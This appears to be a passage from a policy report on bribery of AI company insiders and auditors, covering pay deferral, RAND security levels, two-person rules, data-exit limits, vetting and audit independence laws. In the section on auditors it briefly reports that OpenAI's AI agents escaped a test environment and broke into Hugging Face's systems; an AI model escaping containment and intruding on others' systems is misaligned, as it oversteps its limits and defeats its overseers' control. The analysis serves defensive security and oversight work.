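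In *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018), Bank of England researchers tested bonus rules in a laboratory experiment. Participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus after a bad result, but the effect weakened when they had to hit a performance target to earn the bonus. If developers reward safety staff for getting models released on schedule, deferred pay that they could lose may do less to keep them careful.

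Longer deferral isn't always better. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp model how a bank would redesign its managers' pay if rules required it to defer some of that pay. In their model, moderate deferral reliably makes managers more careful only when they have good enough jobs available elsewhere. Very long deferral makes managers less careful, because they value delayed pay less and the bank responds with contracts that weaken their incentive to control risk. AI engineers have excellent alternatives, so moderate deferral may work for them, but nobody has tested the model on AI companies.

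EU law also requires banks to base the pay of risk and compliance staff on how well those staff meet their own objectives, independently of the results of the businesses they oversee. This is close to Scholl's proposal but less strict, because the same law makes banks pay some senior staff, who can include heads of risk, part of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments.

There is better evidence for giving risk staff status than for any particular way of paying them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that US banking groups with stronger, more independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. One measure of strength was the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Well-run banks may simply have had both good risk managers and good loans, but the finding is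 a reason to give evaluators who forgo shares about the same value in cash. A large pay cut could leave them with less authority over the colleagues whose models they may have to stop.

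## Which controls inside an AI company limit what a bribed employee can do?

Controls inside an AI company limit what a bribed employee can deliver and raise the chance that someone notices. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security for weights. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five levels to algorithmic secrets.

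### Which attackers each level should stop

Each level describes the security a company would need against an attacker with a certain amount of skill, money and time. Each level also includes everything in the levels before it. The budgets below are the most an attacker would spend on a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Insider measures for weights | Added for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
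| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Basic training, access logs | Confidentiality agreements that cover research methods |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Records of all sensitive actions | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | $1 million | Caps on access, two-person approval, six-monthly screening, device sweeps | Formal compartments, software that flags unusual behaviour |
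| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Hardware limits on output, a ban on phones near the weights | Reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Nobody works on the system alone | Government-style clearance, no remote work |

RAND's levels first cover insiders at level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2. The level a company needs against a bribed employee also depends on who is paying. A gang with $1 million could not afford the hypothetical engineer from the earlier example, whose threshold was $1.8 million. A state agency with $10 million could, and it could also give the engineer tools and instructions. A company at level 3 might therefore stop a disgruntled employee who acts alone but not the same employee working with an intelligence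 service.

RAND lists bribery among 38 ways to steal model weights and warns that bribers can hide who they are. An agent might claim to represent a start-up that pays engineers to try a product, or might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that they are trying to slow it down. The employee may never realise that the money is a bribe, and reporting the offer may expose only the cover story.

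RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely on levels 1 and 2 but not on levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Developers' public claims about insiders are hard to compare with these levels. RAND noted in 2024 that companies' safety frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand but set out no concrete security measures. As of February 2026, Anthropic's security standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", the kind of person an intelligence service would try to recruit, from the attackers it covered. OpenAI told Reuters in November 2026 that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. That statement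 covers more attackers, but it describes an aim and does not specify how capable an insider OpenAI expects to stop.

### Fewer people and smaller compartments

Cutting the number of people with access leaves a briber with fewer candidates. At level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts what comes out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. If one employee in 200 would accept a particular offer, a group of 1,000 would contain about five such people, while a group of 20 would have about a 10% chance of containing any. But a short list also lets a briber concentrate on the few people who have access.

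RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company reduced access to a few dozen people at most. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better tools ease this conflict by letting most staff use a model, and even train it further, without being able to read its weights.

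Compartments limit how much any one employee knows. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds code names, lists of named members and monitoring of what moves between compartments. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. A briber who wants a complete training method must then recruit someone in each compartment that holds part of it, and any of those people might report the approach.

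An AI assistant can undo this separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's files may reveal material the user isn't permitted to see. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find OpenAI documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. If an assistant can read more than the person using it, a bribed employee may be able to get restricted information just by asking for it.

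### Requiring two people to agree

Under a two-person rule, a sensitive action needs the approval of at least two people. RAND recommends this at level 3 for changes to sensitive code. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of the weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person a briber approaches has a 10% chance of accepting, a 30% chance of reporting the offer, and a 60% chance of refusing and saying nothing. If one insider is enough, the briber has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of exposure. If the briber needs two insiders and approaches both, the chance that both accept is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that neither reports is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the chance of exposure is 51%.

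A careful briber would wait for one person to accept before approaching another. The chance of success would still be 1%, but the chance of exposure would fall to 33%, because the briber would make a second offer only one time in ten.

The briber can also try someone else after a silent refusal. With unlimited candidates, the briber keeps going until someone either accepts or reports the offer. A briber who needs one insider succeeds if acceptance comes first, which happens 25% of the time (0.1 out of 0.4), and one who needs two succeeds 6.25% of the time. Requiring two insiders then makes success four times less likely instead of ten times, which is a good reason to also keep the number of people with access small.

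These figures assume that each person decides independently, but friends may not. If a corrupt insider recruits a friend who accepts with probability 0.5 and reports with probability 0.05, the chance of success rises to 5%. A manager who picks the approver can get a similar result by choosing someone loyal or too junior to object.

The rule can become even weaker if approvers get used to approving requests without reading them. If they do this with 80% of requests, the briber needs only one corrupt insider and succeeds 8% of the time, almost as often as with no rule.

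| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One insider is enough | 10% | 30% |
| Two needed, both approached | 1% | 51% |
| Two needed, approached one at a time | 1% | 33% |
| Insider recruits a friend | 5% | About 31% |
| Approver reads only 20% of requests, and reports any bad one | 8% | 32% |

A company could restore some independence by having software pick the approver at random from another team. It could also submit harmless requests that ought to fail, to see who approves them. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the approval rule by opening files directly or forcing a change through. At level 4, it recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people can see and block the change. The delay also helps against an attacker who controls two employees' computers and tries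 to approve a change overnight.

RAND suggests that even two people together should need further approval for physical access at level 4. If a third person has to give that approval, the hypothetical briber's chance of success falls to 0.1% and the chance of exposure rises to about 66%, assuming all three people decide independently.

### Limits on how much data can leave

Frontier models are so large that limiting how much data can leave the system makes them slow to steal. In one of the arrangements RAND suggests, researchers can run any code they like on the weights, but each can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, a bribed researcher would need 83 years to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model.

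A thief would need less time than this, because a model can still be useful when each weight is stored less precisely. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file's size, which cuts the time to steal it to about eight years. Ten conspirators could finish in ten months, so RAND also recommends a firm cap on the number of accounts with a quota.

At level 4, hardware limits how much data can leave. The company might use cables so slow that all its connections combined could carry out no more than about 5% of the weights in a year. An engineer with administrator rights could change a limit set in software, but would have to get into the building to raise this one.

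Experts also disagreed about this control. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. It cannot stop every service a briber might buy. An employee who plants a backdoor sends in poisoned data and does not need to take weights out, and one who runs queries for an outsider may need to pass on only a few pages of answers.

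### Logs, screening and declarations

Logging and monitoring help most when a bribed employee has to do something unusual, and are not much help if the briber wants a document that the employee opens every day. From level 2, RAND recommends that companies record every sensitive action in a log whose past entries nobody can edit. At level 3, software also checks for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in the amount of data leaving, and staff inspect a sample by hand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add software that learns how each person normally behaves and flags unusual behavior.

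Anomaly detection also produces many false alarms, because bribed employees are rare. Suppose five people in a company of 5,000 have taken bribes. A system that flags 80% of them and only 1% of honest staff would flag four guilty people and about 50 innocent ones. Investigators would clear roughly 13 people for each one they caught. A company that treated every alert as an accusation would soon lose its staff's goodwill.

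Colleagues may notice warning signs that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, since ordinary behaviour can look suspicious after a conviction. Still, it supports training staff to recognise attempts to bribe them, and RAND suggests that security teams stage fake attempts to test whether people report them. Staff who know about the tests may also report a real offer because they suspect it is a test.

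Screening can find debts, false credentials or undisclosed ties before someone gets access. At security level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach weights or other sensitive systems. At level 4, people with direct access to the weights would go through screening similar to the US programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

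Repeat checks matter because employees' circumstances change after they join. Aviv Nahum, the insider-detection executive, said in Mint that employers traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops later. Past espionage cases support his point. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, whom RAND cites as the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, said his motive was purely financial.

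Employers can also require staff to declare outside income, investments, job offers and foreign contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the reporting of relationships at level 4. A corrupt employee will lie, but the company can dismiss them for that alone. It may be impossible to prove that a consulting fee was a bribe, but it is quite easy to prove that the employee didn't declare it. A declaration rule therefore raises the chance of punishment in the bribe formula. It works less well against payments to relatives, and hardly at all against an unspoken promise of a future job.

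The same list includes compulsory holidays, another level-4 measure. Someone who steals regularly may need to be at work to keep the theft hidden, and a stand-in may notice signs of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps", in which a company plants false information. If each person receives a slightly different version, a leaked copy can be traced to its source. This can identify a researcher who passes on secrets in conversation, but only if the company sees what the buyer received.

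### Physical sweeps and departures

At level 3, RAND suggests searching the premises for intruders as often as every hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. With monthly searches, a device planted on a random day would go undetected for about two weeks on average. The recorder found at OpenAI allegedly captured dozens of meetings in three weeks, so rooms where executives discuss secrets probably need more frequent searches than the rest of the building.

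Exit procedures are cheaper, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place them at level 2. The company cuts off a departing employee's access to systems and buildings, recovers devices, asks for confirmation that no data remains in personal accounts and reminds the person of their confidentiality duty. Exit procedures cannot recover what a researcher remembers, and these steps come too late if the copying happened before the resignation, as xAI alleges in its case against Xuechen Li. A company would also have to check what the employee opened and copied in the preceding weeks.

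### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and let most people use them only indirectly. But algorithmic secrets exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. The engineers who apply a method have to understand it, so the company cannot hide it from them.

Many secrets are also short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A data limit of one gigabyte a month would not slow down someone selling an idea like that.

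The 20 specialists whom RAND consulted for the 2026 report considered human spying the most serious threat to secrets, ahead of hacking. They judged that even attackers with the smallest budgets could exploit former employees or trick current ones. These ratings are the informed opinion of a small group, half of whom contributed without attending the workshop.

A thief with stolen weights and enough computing power can run the model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although they can then use it for many future models. Some methods lose their value within weeks because rivals discover them independently, while others stay valuable for years. Companies can therefore reserve their strictest need-to-know limits for the few ideas likely to last.

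Output limits and isolated servers are the strongest defences of model weights, but they do little to stop a researcher from disclosing what they know. Dividing information into compartments at least restricts how much that researcher knows, and rules about reporting contacts make secret meetings riskier.

### What is known about practice

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, for an article in The Indian Express, that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository. They said that anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Three of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers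 test new models.

OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

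OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to Reuters' sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

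Both accounts could be true, because they differ mainly over how much of the shared code is sensitive. If every engineer could see important methods, OpenAI fell short of the need-to-know sharing that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at level 2. A briber could then have approached almost any engineer instead of a few specialists.

The repository's size once offered some protection because an intruder had to find the valuable parts, but AI agents can now search it quickly. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. Their success suggests that a few ordinary employees' accounts could give access to a great deal of code, which also makes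 such employees worth bribing.

Less is publicly known about controls at Anthropic and Google. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic account records, which neither confirms nor rules out the claim about the Slack channels.

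The known weaknesses in Google's controls came to light in Linwei Ding's case. Prosecutors said, for example, that an intern swiped in for him. Door logs are little use against this unless the company compares them with other records, such as where the employee's laptop connects.

### What the controls cost

The first two levels add little burden because they are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to slow people down, since reviews delay sensitive work. RAND also acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. Its level-3 rules would forbid that access. Some of this software is used for safety research, so rules that make theft harder could also make it harder for a company to discover how its models behave.

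RAND also suggests that at level 3 the security team should have at least 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is more. That would be 265 people at Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees. A company competing with rivals may object more to security slowing its work than to the cost of the staff. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express.

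The highest levels would change how researchers live. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of social media posts and strict rules on foreign travel at level 4, and on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work at level 5. Their experts mostly agreed that such measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense. Specialists from intelligence tended to think soundproof rooms and similar protections were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

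Surveillance can also make employees easier to bribe. Those who feel treated as suspects may feel less guilty about betraying their employer, which lowers the moral cost in the bribe formula. Disgruntled employees are among the attackers whom level 3 should stop. A company can reduce resentment by monitoring sensitive systems closely but leaving staff's private lives alone, telling staff what it records, and applying the same rules to executives. Including executives also matters for security, since they can do more damage than almost anyone else.

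### Vetting by access or by nationality

Companies face pressure to vet people by nationality because some Trump administration officials regard Chinese staff as a security weakness. Doing so could hurt the companies, since China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint.

Anyone who can copy the weights should be vetted thoroughly, whatever their nationality, but people without access to anything sensitive don't need the same checks. A rule aimed at foreigners would have missed Montes and Hanssen, who were both Americans. RAND ties its six-monthly screening to access in this way.

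Excluding a nationality also reduces the risk that someone sells secrets far less than restricting access does. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff come from one country, that each of them has a 0.2% chance of selling secrets and that everyone else has a 0.1% chance. The company should expect 1.3 sellers. Replacing all 300 with people from elsewhere would cut that to 1.0, a fall of 23%. Restricting access to 100 people, regardless of nationality, would leave 0.13 expected sellers with access, a fall of 90%. These numbers are invented, and they favour exclusion by assuming that nationality doubles the risk, which no public evidence establishes. Restricting access also lets the company keep hundreds of researchers whom its rivals would hire.

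Defenders of extra scrutiny reply that governments have more power over some people than others. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government can be threatened through them, while a colleague with no relatives there can't be threatened in this way. RAND notes that attackers can put pressure on a target's family and friends, and cites reports that China has intimidated exiles and others around the world on an unparalleled scale. On this view, a company that ignores foreign ties out of fairness ignores relevant evidence and may also fail to protect the employee.

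The reply is right about coercion, but that is a better reason to ask about specific ties than to judge people by nationality. A company can ask everyone with sensitive access about close relatives abroad, foreign payments, travel and official contacts. A citizen with a business partner in Beijing might then raise more concern than a Chinese national whose whole family lives in California. The questions would still burden immigrants most, and an employee who expects suspicion may hide a threat instead of reporting it, so a company would do better to treat an employee who discloses pressure from a foreign government as someone who needs help.

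Vetting staff according to their access becomes harder to maintain at level 5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for cleared personnel "or an equivalent verification process". The US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a developer that relied on them would exclude most foreign researchers from its most important work. A developer that ran its own equivalent process could judge people individually, but it would lack the government's intelligence on who is working for whom.

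## Can auditors stay independent when AI companies choose and pay them?

Under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Lawmakers can ban the company from paying more for a favourable report, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to please it. The best evidence on a remedy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution far more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Legislators in Illinois and California have passed audit rules that let AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

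### Who checks AI companies now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Ordinary security firms also inspect some developers' networks, but checks on defences specific to AI, such as the protection of model weights, are much less developed.

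Most of these organisations test models rather than audit companies, but that is starting to change. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI systems that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

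Evaluators get their funding from donations and from payments by developers. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. Irregular sells its services to developers.

An evaluator that charges has few possible clients. If the four companies in METR's exercise each hired the same auditor for the same fee, each would provide 25% of its income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pays $1 million a year and normally stays for five years. If a harsh report makes a client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the auditor can expect to lose $2 million by writing one, and that can affect its judgement even if nobody offers a bribe.

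An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. If it can't test new models before release, it has little to show its donors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's recent evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships with the companies, while its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. METR didn't need the Chinese developers' permission because they had published their models' weights, but outsiders can't test an unreleased closed model without the developer's permission.

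A developer can also narrow an investigation without ending it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. These limits may have protected real secrets, and they aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding. But a company with that much control can keep information out of a report without bribing the auditor.

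Personal ties add to the pressure, because many of the people qualified to audit a developer used to work for one and may be judging former colleagues. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees often cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave. Evaluators may also hope to join the company they are reviewing. That hope is probably strongest at government institutes, where pay is furthest below what developers offer.

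### Buying a good report and buying secrets

The audited company might buy a favourable report from its auditor, or a third party might pay the auditor for the company's secrets.

A third party has good reason to target an auditor, because one person may know unpublished information about several developers. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator's threshold was $0.46 million and an engineer's was $1.8 million. A state could therefore pay the evaluator about a quarter of what it would pay the engineer and learn about four companies instead of one, though in less depth.

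Measures that protect an audit's independence can put the company's secrets at risk, and vice versa. Rotating auditors and having a second team repeat the work make it harder for a company to buy a report, but they also expose its secrets to more people. Suppose that each person who learns a training method has a 1% chance of selling it. The chance that at least one of them sells it is about 5% with five people and 18% with 20. Making auditors work on the company's premises and computers protects the secrets, but it also lets the company see what the auditors are looking for.

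Auditors can reduce this conflict by asking only for the access they need to answer a given question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit, and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the audited model's internals. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies told by large language models, access to a single internal layer provided most of the improvement.

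The first two tasks used tiny models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that an auditor measuring bias could work without access to the model's weights, while one who suspects the developer of faking evidence should insist on it.

### How client payment failed in accounting and credit rating

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Enron's 2001 proxy statement lists fees to Andersen of $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work during 2000. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. One of them recorded that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

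Enron's $52 million in fees made up less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so Andersen would have complied with a rule that no client may provide more than 10% of an auditor's income. But Enron was extremely important to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. An income limit for AI auditors should therefore apply to the team and its leader as well as to the whole firm.

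Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict of interest. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have usually paid for the ratings. An issuer could consult several agencies and hire the one that offered the most favorable rating. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's earned $199 million from rating complex financial products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, by then 44% of its revenue. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

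Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also explain many of those downgrades, so the downgrades don't measure how much the fees distorted the ratings. However, the agencies had little commercial reason to improve models that were winning them business.

An auditor's fear of losing its reputation does not always protect the public. Defenders of client payment argue that reputation is an auditor's main asset, and that one caught lying would lose every client. That threat did not protect Enron's shareholders, although Andersen did go on to lose nearly all of its clients. All of a firm's partners share its reputation, but the partner who keeps a big client happy gets much of the reward, perhaps years before anyone discovers the problem. Reputation could protect the public even less in AI. False accounts usually come to light when the money runs out, but a model with a hidden dangerous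 ability may not cause visible harm for a long time, if ever.

### What Brundage and colleagues recommend

The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* borrow heavily from finance and aviation. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain from a larger market for audits. But most of the independence rules they propose would restrict organisations like their own.

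Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require them to disclose indirect holdings, such as those in an index fund. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This exception is a compromise, because so many experts own shares that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. It is also a weak point, because a specialist who holds $5 million of stock may run the test on which the lead auditor's conclusion depends.

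They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other fields often treat a client as worryingly large once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven for the 15% limit, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. A firm could also take on clients outside frontier AI, but this option favours large accounting firms over specialists such as Apollo Research.

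An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, and the auditor should not sell consulting to a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that a fixed fee isn't enough, because an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of a developer could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction. An audit firm might then appoint a lead auditor in name only while the former employee did the real work. Partly for that reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved the quality of financial audits. The person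 who signs also has something to lose if the report is false.

To protect secrets, auditors would use monitored devices or work on the developer's premises, and different auditors could examine different parts of the company. "Clean teams", which companies already use in merger negotiations, let a few people see confidential material but keep them out of decisions in which they could exploit it. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the developer cannot watch, so that it cannot prepare its model for the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

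If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Threatening to withhold access would then be less effective, because a company that withheld it would get a worse report.

The required independence rises through four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit should give.

| Level | Main independence rules | Estimated cost |
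|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, published terms | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Someone other than the developer pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Possibly several million dollars a year |

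Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. At the start of 2026, they considered level 3 at least very difficult to achieve because it requires continuous monitoring and proof that the developer has no hidden training runs. Levels 1 and 2 both allow the developer to pay for the audit. However, a government or an industry fund faces no technical barrier to paying for a level-1 audit now, so policymakers could adopt level 3's outside funding much sooner than its other requirements.

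### The AEF-1 standard

METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and gives evaluators a common starting point for negotiating contracts. Until then, each evaluator had negotiated separately and usually in secret, so a developer could favour whichever one asked for the least.

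According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bans payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also lets evaluators decide what to measure, how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success, rather than only confirming that the developer ran its own tests correctly. This matters because a company that chooses the test can pick an easy one and get a reassuring report even from an honest evaluator.

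A common standard also helps evaluators refuse weak terms. If all eight founders insisted on the same terms, a developer that wanted weaker ones would have to look elsewhere. But the Forum can only recommend AEF-1, and a new firm that needs its first client has a strong incentive to accept weaker terms. Disclosure warns readers that an evaluator depends on one developer, but it does not reduce that dependence.

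### What laws and pledges require

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The bill covers companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The lead auditor would have to sign the report, which would also have to list everyone who worked on it and their conflicts of interest.

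The Illinois General Assembly set no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditor the developer hires, which will normally be a firm. It doesn't clearly forbid the firm's employees from owning shares in the developer, though the report would have to disclose those shares as a conflict. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which protects secrets but could leave an honest auditor without the evidence to defend a disputed finding. The developer also redacts the report before sending a copy to the state.

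Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told The X Radio that lawmakers were comfortable with the audit requirement because small specialist firms and international accounting firms could do the audits. Lawmakers also postponed the requirement's start from 2027 to 2028. The state attorney general could seek up to $3 million for each violation, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for half an hour at its third-quarter rate.

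California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state will develop criteria by 2028 and then designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems, though developers don't have to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations accept payment at reasonable market rates from the party they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

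An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to buy a favourable assessment. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate might have saved a company billions of dollars in damages. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private oversight of AI, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

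The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029 anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must join a public register, and people will be able to report misconduct to the state. Under the final wording, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who had an important role at the audited company in the matter under review within the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

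The law is much weaker on jobs after the audit. An auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept work with the company during the audit, but may do so as soon as it ends. Earlier drafts would have banned the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterward. The shorter ban covers open negotiations, but not an understanding that both sides leave unspoken until the report is out. Legislators may have feared that a longer ban would discourage experts from becoming auditors, which is a real drawback in such a small field. But a 12-month wait would have made a job offer much less useful as a bribe.

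In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. Signing is voluntary, though it makes compliance with the EU's AI Act easier to show. Brundage and colleagues note that the duty depends on whether a company can find qualified evaluators. The shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse the companies that most need external evaluation from getting it. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

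Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with far more access than usual. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger body of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Because embedded evaluators spend every day among a developer's staff, they may come to share the staff's views, and they will have many chances to discuss a job.

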